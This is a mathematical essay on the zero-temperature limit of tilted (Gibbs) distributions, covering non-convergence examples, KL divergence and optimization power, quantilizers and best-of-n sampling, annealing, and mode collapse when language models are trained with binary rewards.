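So far, the reward near each maximum has had a simple form, such as a quadratic. Ievlev points out that without such an assumption, even a continuous function of one variable may have no single asymptotic form. Two tied peaks can then repeatedly overtake each other in probability as β grows.

For example, let q be uniform on an interval, and build each peak from nested terraces joined by steep but continuous slopes. Peak A has terraces of width 1, 0.01 and so on, with shortfalls of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and so on. Peak B has terraces of width 0.1, 0.001 and so on, with shortfalls of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹⁰ and so on. Each terrace holds most of its peak's probability until β reaches about one over its shortfall, after which the next terrace inward holds most of it.

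| β | Main terrace of A | Main terrace of B | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | width 1 | width 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 10⁵ | width 0.01 | width 0.1 | 1 to 9 |
| 10⁷ | width 0.01 | width 0.001 | 9 to 1 |

The pattern continues forever, so p_β has no limit, although the expected reward still converges to r*.

Physicists have found the same behaviour when the options are infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Each position contributes to the reward according to the symbols around it. The total reward of an infinite sequence is usually infinite or undefined, so the definition of the Gibbs distribution uses averages. Among all distributions that stay the same when the sequence is shifted, the Gibbs distribution maximizes the expected reward per symbol plus 1/β times the entropy per symbol.

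The limit exists if the rewards are locally constant, meaning that each position's contribution depends on only a fixed number of neighbouring symbols. *Zero-Temperature Limit of One-Dimensional Gibbs States via Renormalization* (Chazottes, Gambaudo and Ugalde, 2009) proves this by simplifying the problem repeatedly. The best sequences fall into finitely many groups, and any group with less than the highest entropy per symbol drops out. The proof then treats each remaining group as a single symbol, with new rewards for moving between groups. The result is a smaller problem of the same kind, and repeating these steps finitely many times gives the weights. The distribution also approaches its limit exponentially fast.

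Chazottes and colleagues mention a case in which three constant sequences tie for best, but in the zero-temperature limit two have probability 1/2 each and the third has probability 0.

Bissacot, Garibaldi and Thieullen (2015), in *Zero-temperature phase diagram for double-well type potentials in the summable variation class*, work out the weights when exactly two sequences tie, all zeros and all ones. In their model, repeating a symbol is free, but each completed run of equal symbols has a cost that depends on its length. Suppose that every run of ones costs 1 and every run of two or more zeros costs 3. Their formulas then give the following limits:

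| Cost of a single zero | Probability of all zeros | Probability of all ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

A single zero in a long run of ones is a small defect. When the penalty for such a defect is low, many more sequences are close to all ones than to all zeros. Defects become extremely rare as β grows, but so do switches between long runs of zeros and long runs of ones. The balance between these two effects determines the weights of the two tied sequences, so the weights depend on the defect penalty even though neither sequence contains a defect. At a penalty of 1, the effects are equally strong, and the odds are the square of the golden ratio, about 2.6 to 1, in favor of all ones.

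In this model, the limit can fail to exist only if, for both symbols, the penalty for a run tends to zero as the run gets longer. Bissacot and colleagues construct penalties of this kind that make the distribution alternate between nearly all zeros and nearly all ones as β increases.

Chazottes and Hochman (2009), in *On the Zero-Temperature Limit of Gibbs States*, had already found an example with two symbols that does not converge, contrary to a common belief that the limit should exist whenever each position has finitely many states. Their reward is minus the distance from a sequence to a set of perfect sequences. This distance halves with each further symbol on which the sequence agrees with a perfect one, so violations that show up only over long stretches lower the reward by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the length of the stretch.

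The perfect sequences are built from two types of blocks. Type A blocks are mostly zeros, and the first ones are 00000 and 01000. Type B blocks are mostly ones, and the first ones are 11111 and 10111. Each stage combines the previous blocks into longer ones. At odd stages, a new A block repeats one old A block many times, while a new B block joins old B blocks in any order, so the number of B blocks grows rapidly and the number of A blocks stays the same. At even stages, A and B swap roles. With enough repetitions at each stage, the number of blocks of the growing type exceeds the hundredth power of the number of blocks of the other type.

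At a given β, the draws follow the rules for perfect sequences only up to a certain block length, because the entropy gained by breaking longer-range rules outweighs the penalty. Blocks of both types satisfy the rules up to that length, so the type with more blocks gets nearly all the probability. As β rises, the relevant blocks get longer and the more numerous type alternates between B and A, so the fraction of zeros keeps swinging between less than one third and more than two thirds. Unlike in the locally constant case, entropy per symbol doesn't break the tie between the perfect sequences, because it is zero for both types.

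The temperatures in this construction are extremely low. At the first stage after the starting blocks, β already exceeds 2 to the power of 12 million.

In three or more dimensions, the limit can fail to exist even for locally constant rewards. Chazottes and Hochman prove this using earlier results that convert one-dimensional constructions into finite-range rules on higher-dimensional grids. Several Gibbs distributions may exist there at the same temperature, and they prove that convergence can fail however one is chosen for each β, provided that each chosen distribution is the same at every position. Bissacot and colleagues credit Coronel and Rivera-Letelier with an example in two dimensions.

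By the proof for finite lists, the limit always exists for sequences of any fixed finite length. But at any given β, a long enough finite sequence has nearly the same statistics as an infinite one, so its distribution can alternate many times as β grows before it settles.

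## Is infinite inverse temperature the same as infinite optimization?

β is a multiplier on the reward, and making it infinite need not make the amount of optimization infinite. The KL divergence of p_β from q measures how far the sampler has moved from where it started. With a finite list of options, this divergence stays finite even at β = ∞.

### How divergence grows with β

The logarithm of p_β(x)/q(x) is β·r(x) − log Z(β). Averaging it over draws from p_β gives

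KL(p_β‖q) = β·E[r] − log Z(β).

The derivative of log Z is E[r], and the derivative of E[r] is Var[r]. By the product rule, the right-hand side therefore changes at the rate E[r] + β·Var[r] − E[r], which leaves

d/dβ of KL(p_β‖q) = β·Var[r].

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives both formulas for a controller tilted towards higher-value actions. The rate is zero at β = 0 and falls back towards zero once nearly all draws have the same reward.

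In the limit, p_β is q restricted to M, whose log-ratio to q is log(1/q(M)) for every draw, so

KL(p_β‖q) → log(1/q(M)).

No β can exceed this value, because the divergence never falls as β rises. For a best option with a reference probability of one in a million and a lead of 1 over all the others, the numbers are:

| β | Probability of the best option | KL from q (nats) | KL from q (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
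| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 13.8 | 0.50 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 13.77 | 19.87 |
| ∞ | 1 | 13.82 | 19.93 |

Nearly all the growth happens between β = 10 and β = 20. Going from 20 to infinity adds 0.04 nats. With a larger lead, the growth would happen at lower β, but the final value would still be 13.8 nats.

The size of the rewards is a poor guide to the divergence unless one also knows where q puts its probability. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* illustrates this with eight options whose rewards always lie between 0 and 1. At the same β, the divergence is much larger when the high rewards go to options that are rare under q than when they go to common ones.

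In the random energy model, with 2^N options and rewards of variance N, the divergence grows as β²N/2 up to the freezing point. It reaches N·log 2 at that point, which to leading order equals its value at infinite β.

### Growth on a continuum

If q gives M probability zero, log(1/q(M)) is infinite and the divergence grows without bound as β increases, though it can grow very slowly. Near a smooth isolated maximum in d dimensions, the variance of the reward is about d/(2β²), so the divergence grows with β at a rate of β·Var[r], or about d/(2β). This integrates to the (d/2)·log β given earlier, plus a constant.

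With the reward −x²/2 and a uniform q on the interval from −1 to 1, the divergence from q is 1.6 nats at β = 100, 6.2 at β = one million and 13.1 at β = one trillion. Even the last figure is smaller than the 13.8 nats for a sampler that always picks a one-in-a-million option from a list.

The divergence grows even more slowly when the peak is flatter. If the reference probability of falling short of the maximum by at most s is proportional to s^a, the variance is about a/β² and the divergence grows like a·log β. For a peak that falls off like x⁴ in one dimension, a is 1/4.

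### Optimization power

The limit log(1/q(M)) also comes out of a definition that doesn't involve temperature. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to rank outcomes by preference and ask what share of all outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. The optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. If q measures the share, then

OP(x) = log₂(1 / q(reward ≥ r(x))).

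*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the definition with a default distribution as q. For example, achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. For an option in M, the outcomes at least as good are those in M, so its optimization power is log₂(1/q(M)), which equals the limiting divergence in bits.

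At finite β, the divergence is never larger than the average optimization power of the draws. If tilting multiplies the probability of x by some factor, it multiplies the probability of every option at least as good as x by at least that factor. The new total probability of these options cannot exceed 1, so the factor is at most 1/q(reward ≥ r(x)). Each log-ratio is therefore at most the option's optimization power. At β = 13.8 in the table above, the divergence is 9 bits and the average optimization power is 10 bits.

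One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure has the same flaw as a p-value, since it counts outcomes that didn't happen. The commenter argued that evidence for an optimizer depends on the ratio of the actual outcome's probability with an optimizer to its probability without one. If every optimizer under consideration would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer. The KL divergence avoids this problem because it averages the logarithm of this ratio.

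Both measures leave out effort. Another commenter compared climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest peak among many. If the two summits are equally rare, reaching either one counts as the same number of bits, although the second search seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the structure of the space relative to a particular search method. I think that is a fair answer for a definition, but it means that 20 bits may take very little time or a very long time to achieve.

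The choice of q matters at least as much. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The measure reflects this difference only if the default distribution does, and the commenter thought that finding the right default was essentially the whole problem. A tilted distribution is defined in terms of q, but the measured amount of optimization still depends on which q is used. If q already picks the best option 90% of the time, taking β to infinity adds only about 0.1 nats.

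### β depends on the scale of the reward

The tilted distribution depends on β and r only through their product β·r, so the effect of one unit of β depends on the scale of the reward, whereas a nat means the same thing in every problem. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the equivalent fact that, in training with a KL penalty, multiplying the reward and the penalty weight by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

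In decision theory, the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from an agent's choices between gambles, but determines it only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. A finite β is therefore large or small only relative to the scale chosen for the reward, while an infinite β stays infinite under any such rescaling.

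*Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats any measure of optimization that changes when the utilities are rescaled as suspect. One candidate comes from John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing a cross-entropy, with a softmax of the utilities as the target. If we measure optimization by the bits saved, each extra unit of utility counts as one extra bit, so doubling the utilities doubles the measure. Another candidate, based on the share of expected utility above the worst outcome, doesn't change under rescaling, but adding a terrible outcome with probability zero can make it arbitrarily small.

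The divergence between two given distributions passes the test because it doesn't refer to utilities. A designer can also set the divergence instead of β. Dong and colleagues limit the divergence and adjust the penalty during training to stay within that limit, mainly because a fixed large β magnifies errors in the learned values. Their method succeeded on 68% of attempts across 50 simulated control tasks, compared with 46% for the strongest alternative they tested.

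### Quantilizers and best-of-n

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to a maximizer, samples from the top fraction f of q, ranked by reward. With f = 1 it samples from q itself, and as f shrinks to zero it picks the highest-reward option that has nonzero probability under q (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). A quantilizer never multiplies an option's probability by more than 1/f, so its divergence from q is at most log(1/f).

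Once f is smaller than the reference probability of the top-ranked option, shrinking it further changes nothing. Ties complicate this because Carey's definition ranks tied options in an arbitrary order. In the earlier example, where X and Y tie for best with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, a quantilizer that ranks Y first ends up always choosing Y. Its divergence is then log 100, or 4.6 nats, while p_β keeps both options and its divergence approaches log 10, or 2.3 nats.

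Best-of-n draws n samples from q and keeps the one with the highest reward. To find its divergence, suppose that rewards vary continuously, so ties never occur. Let u be the fraction of q that scores below the chosen option. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. Averaging the logarithm of the density gives

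KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is in general only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The paper's simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but at n = 100 the formula gives 3.6. The formula is accurate as long as the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. Once n is much larger than one over the reference probability of the best response, nearly every batch contains that response, so extra samples barely change the output distribution, while the formula's value keeps growing.

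If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it has the same limit as p_β on a finite list. The samples that land in M are independent draws from q restricted to M, so choosing one of them at random preserves the proportions of q.

The three samplers earn different rewards for the same divergence. This comparison assumes that rewards under q have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and it matches the other two samplers to best-of-n:

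| n | KL from q (nats) | Tilted distribution | Best-of-n | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 3.08 |

The tilted distribution p_β has the highest expected reward of any distribution with the same divergence from the base distribution. The quantilizer has the highest expected reward of any distribution that multiplies each base probability by at most 1/f. Best-of-n multiplies probabilities by at most n, but when rewards are normally distributed, p_β multiplies some probabilities by arbitrarily large factors for any positive β.

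Quantilizers and best-of-n also depend on the rewards only through their order. In the example with A, B and C, lowering B's reward from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves both unchanged but raises the probability of A under p_β from 0.73 to 0.9998 at β = 10.

Soft best-of-n combines β and n by drawing n samples from q and choosing one with a softmax at inverse temperature β. Letting n go to infinity at fixed β gives p_β, and letting β go to infinity at fixed n gives ordinary best-of-n. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that the divergence of soft best-of-n from q never exceeds that of p_β. With four samples, the divergence is at most 0.64 nats even at infinite β.

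### Why best-of-n resembles the tilted distribution

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) explain why best-of-n comes so close to the optimal trade-off when outputs are long. They assume that the model generates m tokens independently from one distribution, and that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each token. They allow a divergence of δ nats per token and set n = exp(mδ).

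Their argument starts with the rate function I. Under q, the average reward per token reaches a high level s with probability about exp(−m·I(s)). The best of exp(mδ) samples therefore has an average reward near the s at which I(s) = δ. The tilted distribution with a divergence of mδ has the same average reward, because I(s) is also the smallest divergence per token that can raise the average to s.

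Equal rewards then imply similar distributions. If a distribution diverges from q no more than p_β does, and its expected reward is within ε of p_β's, then its divergence from p_β is at most β·ε. This follows from the identity that showed p_β to be the unique optimum. Best-of-n meets the divergence condition because its divergence from q is at most log n = mδ. The divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution, divided by m, therefore goes to zero.

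Dividing by m matters because the total divergence can still grow with m. If token rewards are normally distributed, it grows like ½·log m. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, n would be about 10⁴³, and the two distributions would be about 2 nats apart, while each would be about 100 nats from q.

Best-of-n also makes the tokens depend on one another, which tilting does not do under these assumptions. In an example from Yang and colleagues with two tokens and n = 2, each token takes its best value 33% of the time. If the tokens were independent, both would do so 11% of the time, but they actually do so 8% of the time.

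The two methods can also stay close on short outputs. Yang and colleagues tested randomly generated reference distributions and rewards, and found that with more than 1,000 options the divergence between the methods was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten options, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

Real language models don't choose each token independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The extension requires that the model can get from any context to any other and doesn't cycle through contexts with a fixed period. The reward must still be a sum of terms that each depend on neighbouring tokens, which suits a penalty on repetition better than a grade for the correctness of a whole answer.

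They also find that, for a single draw with continuous rewards, the two methods agree exactly only if the shortfall from the maximum has an exponential distribution under q. If its rate is λ, the smallest of n independent shortfalls is exponential with rate nλ. Tilting adds β to the rate, so the distributions coincide when β = (n − 1)·λ.

With λ = 1, best-of-1,000 therefore corresponds to β = 999. With the normal rewards in the table, β = 3.4 gives the same divergence of 5.91 nats. The same divergence can correspond to very different values of β, even when the rewards have the same variance under q, as they do here.

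### Bits of choice

Bits of optimization can also be interpreted as freedom of choice. A quantilizer with f = 2^(−k) does about as well as a perfect optimizer that may only use strategies that can be described in about k bits. The argument requires q to give every strategy with a k-bit description a probability of at least 2^(−(k+c)), for some constant c. This would hold if, for example, q generated strategies by running random programs.

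In one direction, the best strategy with a k-bit description has reference probability at least 2^(−(k+c)), so a quantilizer that samples from the top 2^(−(k+c)) fraction draws only strategies that are at least as good.

In the other direction, a pseudorandom generator can list strategies that look like samples from q. About one in 2^k of them belongs to the top 2^(−k), so the first such strategy almost certainly appears within a few times 2^k entries. Specifying its position takes k bits plus a constant, and describing the generator adds another constant. An optimizer with that many bits can therefore output this strategy or a better one.

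The constants can matter, since 20 extra bits shrink the fraction by a factor of about a million. The comparison also leaves out the work of finding the strategy. But it makes small numbers of bits easy to picture. For example, if q imitates a person, a quantilizer with f = 1/4 performs roughly like that person making four attempts and having an adviser pick the best one. The adviser contributes two bits by choosing among the four.

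### Three meanings of "unbounded"

"Unbounded optimization" may refer to β, to the divergence from q or to the set of options, and these don't have to go together.

| Case | β | Set of options | Divergence from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list, best option has probability one in a million | → ∞ | finite | → 13.8 nats |
| Options 1, 2, 3, … with probabilities 2^(−k), option 20 is best | → ∞ | infinite | → 13.9 nats |
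| Smooth peak on an interval | → ∞ | infinite | → ∞ |
| Normal rewards with variance 1 | 10 | infinite | 50 nats |
| Exponential rewards with rate 1 | → 1 | infinite | → ∞ |

The ceiling of log(1/q(M)) also applies to the infinite list, by the same comparison of net payoffs that settled ties between optimal policies. With normal rewards of variance v, the divergence grows at rate β·v, so it equals β²v/2 and has no ceiling. With exponential rewards, the divergence is finite at every β below 1 but grows without limit as β approaches 1, reaching 6.7 nats at β = 0.9 and 992 at β = 0.999.

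If the list of options is finite and every option has positive reference probability, no sampler can have infinite divergence, because the divergence can't exceed the logarithm of one over the smallest reference probability. Adding options raises this bound. If q is uniform and there is one best option, doubling the number of options adds one bit to the divergence at infinite β.

The ceiling can still be very high. Suppose the best answer to a question is 1,000 tokens long and q gives each token a probability of about 0.6, given the ones before it. The whole answer then has a reference probability of about e^(−511), so always producing it takes a divergence of about 511 nats, while best-of-n with a thousand samples reaches at most 5.9 nats.

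## Can real algorithms reach the limit?

A computer can easily reach the limit for a short list of options by scoring every option and keeping the best. Most interesting lists are too long for that, so an algorithm has to search for the maximizers by sampling, or train a model to produce them.

### Drawing until a maximizer appears

The simplest method is to draw from q until a member of M turns up, and that member is an exact draw from the limit. Each draw succeeds with probability q(M), so the average number of tries is 1/q(M). This average is the exponential of the limiting KL divergence, log(1/q(M)), so every extra bit of divergence doubles it. A one-in-a-million option takes a million tries on average, and the 1,000-token answer with a limiting divergence of 511 nats would take about 10²²².

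Rejection sampling extends this to finite β. It accepts a draw x with probability exp(−β·(r* − r(x))) and otherwise tries again, which takes exp(β·r*)/Z(β) tries on average. If r is 1 higher for the one-in-a-million option than for every other option, the average is 148 tries at β = 5, about 22,000 at β = 10 and nearly a million at β = 20. At β = 10 the divergence from q is only 0.19 nats, so the average number of tries at moderate β can be far higher than the exponential of the divergence.

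Both versions require knowing r*, or at least recognizing a maximizer on sight. A pass-or-fail test makes that possible, but most rewards don't.

### Crossing barriers

A local sampler starts from one option and repeatedly makes small changes to it, whereas independent sampling makes no use of earlier draws. The Metropolis rule, for example, always accepts a change that raises the reward, and accepts one that lowers it by s with probability exp(−β·s). In a continuous space, Langevin dynamics moves uphill on the reward with added random noise, which is stronger at higher temperatures. After a long enough run at a fixed β, either method produces draws from p_β, where the reference is uniform over discrete options or ordinary volume in a continuous space.

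How long the sampler must run depends on the barriers between peaks. To reach a better peak, it may have to pass through options with lower rewards. The barrier is the drop in reward from the current peak to the lowest point on the best available route. By the large-deviation estimate, a sampler from p_β is near that lowest point about exp(−β × barrier) times as often as it is near the current peak, so a crossing takes time of order exp(β × barrier).

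Kontoyiannis and Meyn measured how long Langevin dynamics takes to become nearly independent of its starting point on the six-hump camel function, a standard two-dimensional test problem with two equally good optima and a barrier of 1.03 between them. It takes about 0.2 time units at β = 0.1 and 54 at β = 5. The same exponential growth implies a few hundred million units at β = 20.

More peaks do not necessarily make the time to forget the start grow faster with β. The second test problem, the Rastrigin function, has 63 local optima in one dimension and about 10¹⁸ in ten, but the largest barrier is 19.3 in both cases. Each coordinate contributes separately to the reward, so the sampler can cross barriers in all of them at once, and the time grows at the same exponential rate in β. Even so, a barrier of 19.3 multiplies that time by about 200 million at β = 1.

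### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metals, raises β during the run. The sampler crosses barriers easily early on and later settles on high rewards. The difficulty is raising β slowly enough.

Stuart and Donald Geman proved in 1984, in work on restoring noisy images, that a logarithmic schedule is slow enough. If β at step k is at most log(k)/c, where c is the number of pixels times the range of possible rewards (highest minus lowest), the sampler's distribution converges to the zero-temperature limit. That limit is uniform over M because their reference distribution is uniform. The guarantee is of little practical use because, for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, β needs at least e^10,000 steps to reach 1 divided by the range of rewards.

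Bruce Hajek found the exact condition for reaching M in 1988. The depth of a local peak is the smallest drop in reward that the sampler must accept on its way to something better. Let d be the greatest depth of any peak outside M. For finitely many options and a β that rises to infinity, Hajek proved, under mild conditions on the allowed moves, that the probability of being in M tends to 1 if and only if

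Σ exp(−β_k · d) = ∞,

where β_k is the inverse temperature at step k. Each term is roughly the chance of escaping from the deepest trap at that step. If the sum is finite, the chances of escape eventually run out, and a sampler that is still in the trap may stay there forever. With β_k = log(k + 1)/c the terms are (k + 1)^(−d/c), and their sum is infinite exactly when c is at least d. The logarithm is therefore unavoidable, although the constant can be much smaller than the one in the Gemans' theorem.

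Logarithmic cooling is slow even with a good constant. For c = 2, reaching β = 10 takes about 500 million steps, and reaching β = 20 takes the square of that number. In practice, people usually raise β by a fixed percentage at each step, which makes Hajek's sum finite. If β rises by 1% per step and the deepest trap has depth 1, the terms from β = 5 onwards add up to 0.12, so a sampler in the trap at that point has only about a 12% chance of ever leaving. People accept this risk because a fast schedule finishes in a reasonable time and they can run it many times.

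Hajek's theorem also guarantees less than the Gemans' does. Barriers between tied maximizers don't count towards d, because a sampler in M has nothing better to reach. The sampler's probability of being in M can therefore approach 1 while being split among the tied options differently from the limit of p_β.

### Restarts instead of cold sampling

Kontoyiannis and Meyn calculate how many steps annealing needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose the reward must be within ε of the best, with a failure probability of at most δ. At low temperature, a draw from p_β falls short by more than ε with probability about exp(−βε), so β has to reach log(1/δ)/ε. Logarithmic cooling with constant c takes exp(cβ) steps to reach this β, or (1/δ)^(c/ε). With c = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is about 10²⁶ steps.

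Their alternative first runs N independent Langevin samplers at a fixed, fairly high temperature and records the best point that any of them visits. It then sets the temperature to zero and climbs uphill from that point. The samplers only have to find the slope that leads to a best option, because the climb then reaches accuracy ε in time proportional to log(1/ε). If each sampler fails with probability δ^(1/N), all N fail with probability δ, so each can run at a temperature N times higher than a single sampler could. If N grows suitably with log(1/δ), the time for the first phase grows only slightly faster than log(1/δ).

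In their tests, each method had to come within 10⁻⁵ of the optimum with a failure rate of at most 5%. On the six-hump camel function, the restarted samplers needed 0.05 seconds of computing and annealing needed 2.2 seconds. On the two-dimensional Rastrigin function, annealing never succeeded in 200 runs, even with five times the computing that the restarted samplers needed. It spent most of that time cooling from a temperature of 38.5 to 4.4, while the restarted samplers explored at a temperature of 4 from the start.

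High-dimensional problems still take a lot of computation. On the ten-dimensional Rastrigin function, the restart method needed about nine hours and 300 samplers. The best temperature for this problem was about a tenth of the one recommended by the low-temperature theory.

This method finds a maximizer without drawing from p_β at a large β, so it doesn't reproduce how the limit splits probability between tied maximizers. Kontoyiannis and Meyn saw this in a variant that starts climbing as soon as a single sampler gets close to an optimum. On the camel function at β = 5, the variant rarely reached the optimum farther from its fixed starting point, although p_β gives both optima the same probability.

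### Why cold sampling is hard in the worst case

Kontoyiannis and Meyn also count how many independent draws from p_β would be enough if producing them took no computation. They point out that this count is flawed because, if lowering the temperature took no computation, a single draw at a low enough temperature would solve the optimization problem.

This remark is the core of a hardness proof. Take n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions on them, and let the reward be the number of conditions that hold. With a uniform q there are 2^n options, and the gap Δ is at least 1 because rewards are whole numbers. The exponential bound for finite lists then gives

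p_β(outside M) ≤ 2^n · exp(−β).

At β = n the right-hand side is (2/e)^n, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for n = 100. One draw at this modest β is almost certain to satisfy as many conditions as possible. A sampler that worked quickly for every such reward would therefore quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do this, though nobody has proved it.

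Sampling from the limit can be harder than finding a maximizer. Let the options be sets of nodes in a network, with reward 1 if no two nodes in the set are connected and 0 otherwise. The empty set is a maximizer, so finding one is trivial. The zero-temperature limit with a uniform q is the uniform distribution over all sets with reward 1. Allan Sly proved in 2010 that no fast algorithm can sample from this distribution, even approximately, on every network with at most six connections per node, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly.

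These results rule out a general-purpose method that stays tractable as β grows. They concern the worst case, and many rewards are easy.

### Training with pass-or-fail rewards

Developers train language models to produce good answers directly, instead of running a new search for every question. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training usually includes the KL penalty, with the base model as q, so weakening the penalty amounts to raising β.

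Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this objective asks for. If the base model answers correctly with probability v, the optimum p_β does so with probability

v·exp(β) / (1 − v + v·exp(β)).

A 90% success rate requires β = 4.4 if v is 10%, but only β = 2.2 if v is 50%. With β fixed at 4.4, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% on one question but from 0.1% to only 7.5% on another. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target success rate instead of β.

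As β grows, p_β approaches the base model conditioned on being correct, as it does whenever options tie. Dymetman's new result concerns how the approach looks in KL divergence, which depends on the order of its arguments. Every correct answer has the same ratio between its limiting probability and its probability under p_β, and the logarithm of that ratio is

KL(limit‖p_β) = log(1 + ((1 − v)/v)·exp(−β)),

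which goes to zero. In the other order, KL(p_β‖limit) is infinite at every finite β, because p_β gives wrong answers some probability and the limit gives them none.

This matters for training because maximizing the objective amounts to minimizing KL(π‖p_β), where π is the trained model. Minimizing KL(π‖limit) instead would not work, because it is infinite for every language model and so cannot be used to rank them. A language model samples each token from a softmax, so it gives every answer a positive probability, including wrong answers, which have zero probability in the limit.

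### Correctness outweighs closeness

Dymetman illustrates the consequences with five possible outputs, of which the first three are correct. The base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so the limit is 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. He compares the limit with three other candidates:

- a close candidate, which follows the limit 93% of the time and is otherwise wrong
- a lopsided candidate, with probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.01
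- a candidate that always gives the first output

The last three columns of the table give each candidate's net payoff, and distance means total variation distance.

| Candidate | Correct | Distance from limit | KL from q (nats) | β = 5 | β = 20 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 100% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.861 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Close | 93% | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.842 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 0.54 | 1.22 | 0.735 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
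| Always the first output | 100% | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.539 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

The limit has the highest payoff in all three columns. If the model can't represent it, the best remaining candidate is the close one at β = 5, the lopsided one at β = 20, and the one that always gives the same output at β = 100. The difference in payoff between two candidates is their difference in correctness minus 1/β times their difference in divergence. As β rises, the divergence term shrinks, so the more correct candidate eventually has the higher payoff.

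### When the model cannot represent the limit

Real models probably can't represent the limit for most tests of correctness. By Bayes' rule, the limit picks each next token with its base probability multiplied by

(chance that the base model finishes correctly after this token) / (chance that it finishes correctly from the text so far).

To reproduce this, the model has to compute, at every step of a proof or program, how likely each continuation is to lead to a correct result. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier, since the model only needs to give each successive token of that answer a high probability. Dymetman argues that the most reliable achievable models therefore tend to repeat a few answers, and that a high β pushes training towards such models. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

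*Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration* (2022) gives a simpler example of the problem. The reward has four separate groups of equally good actions, but the policy is a normal distribution with a single peak, so it covers only one group. The random starting point of training determines which one.

Dymetman tests the prediction on a language small enough for exact calculation. It has three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and all sequences are three tokens long. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27. In the base model, each token depends on all the earlier ones, and about 35% of its outputs are correct. The trained model is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. When it chooses the last token, it has no access to the first. Gradient ascent from the base model gives these results:

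| β | Most probable sequences | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely | 2.52 |
| 5 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) | 1.10 |
| 10 | 000 (97%) | 0.22 |
| 100 | 000 (99.6%) | 0.04 |

The success rate rises to nearly 100%, but the entropy falls far below the limit's 2.0 nats. The final model's total variation distance from the limit is 0.67, although another bigram model comes within 0.37. The pattern was the same for eight randomly generated base models.

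The collapse in this experiment seems to have two causes. The bigram restriction explains why only three sequences are left at β = 5. A bigram model can always be correct by copying the previous token, which produces 000, 111 and 222, and no bigram model that is always correct can produce more than three sequences. The restriction doesn't explain the further collapse onto 000, because a model that kept all three sequences in their base proportions would also always be correct. That model would be closer to q and so have a higher payoff, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

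One of Dymetman's results supports this reading. When he removed the restriction, so that the model could represent the limit exactly, training at high β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so the outcome depends on the path as well as the final temperature, as it does in annealing.

### Why gradient ascent favours the leader

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify one reason why training without a penalty can collapse even among equally good answers. They study gradient ascent in continuous time on the scores, or logits, that a softmax turns into probabilities. If a(x) is the reward of x minus the current average, the log-odds between two options change at the rate

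p(x)·a(x) − p(y)·a(y).

Under natural policy gradient, the log of the ratio between two options' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to a(x) − a(y), which is zero for tied options. Ordinary softmax policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the option's own probability, so the likelier of two correct answers becomes even more likely relative to the other.

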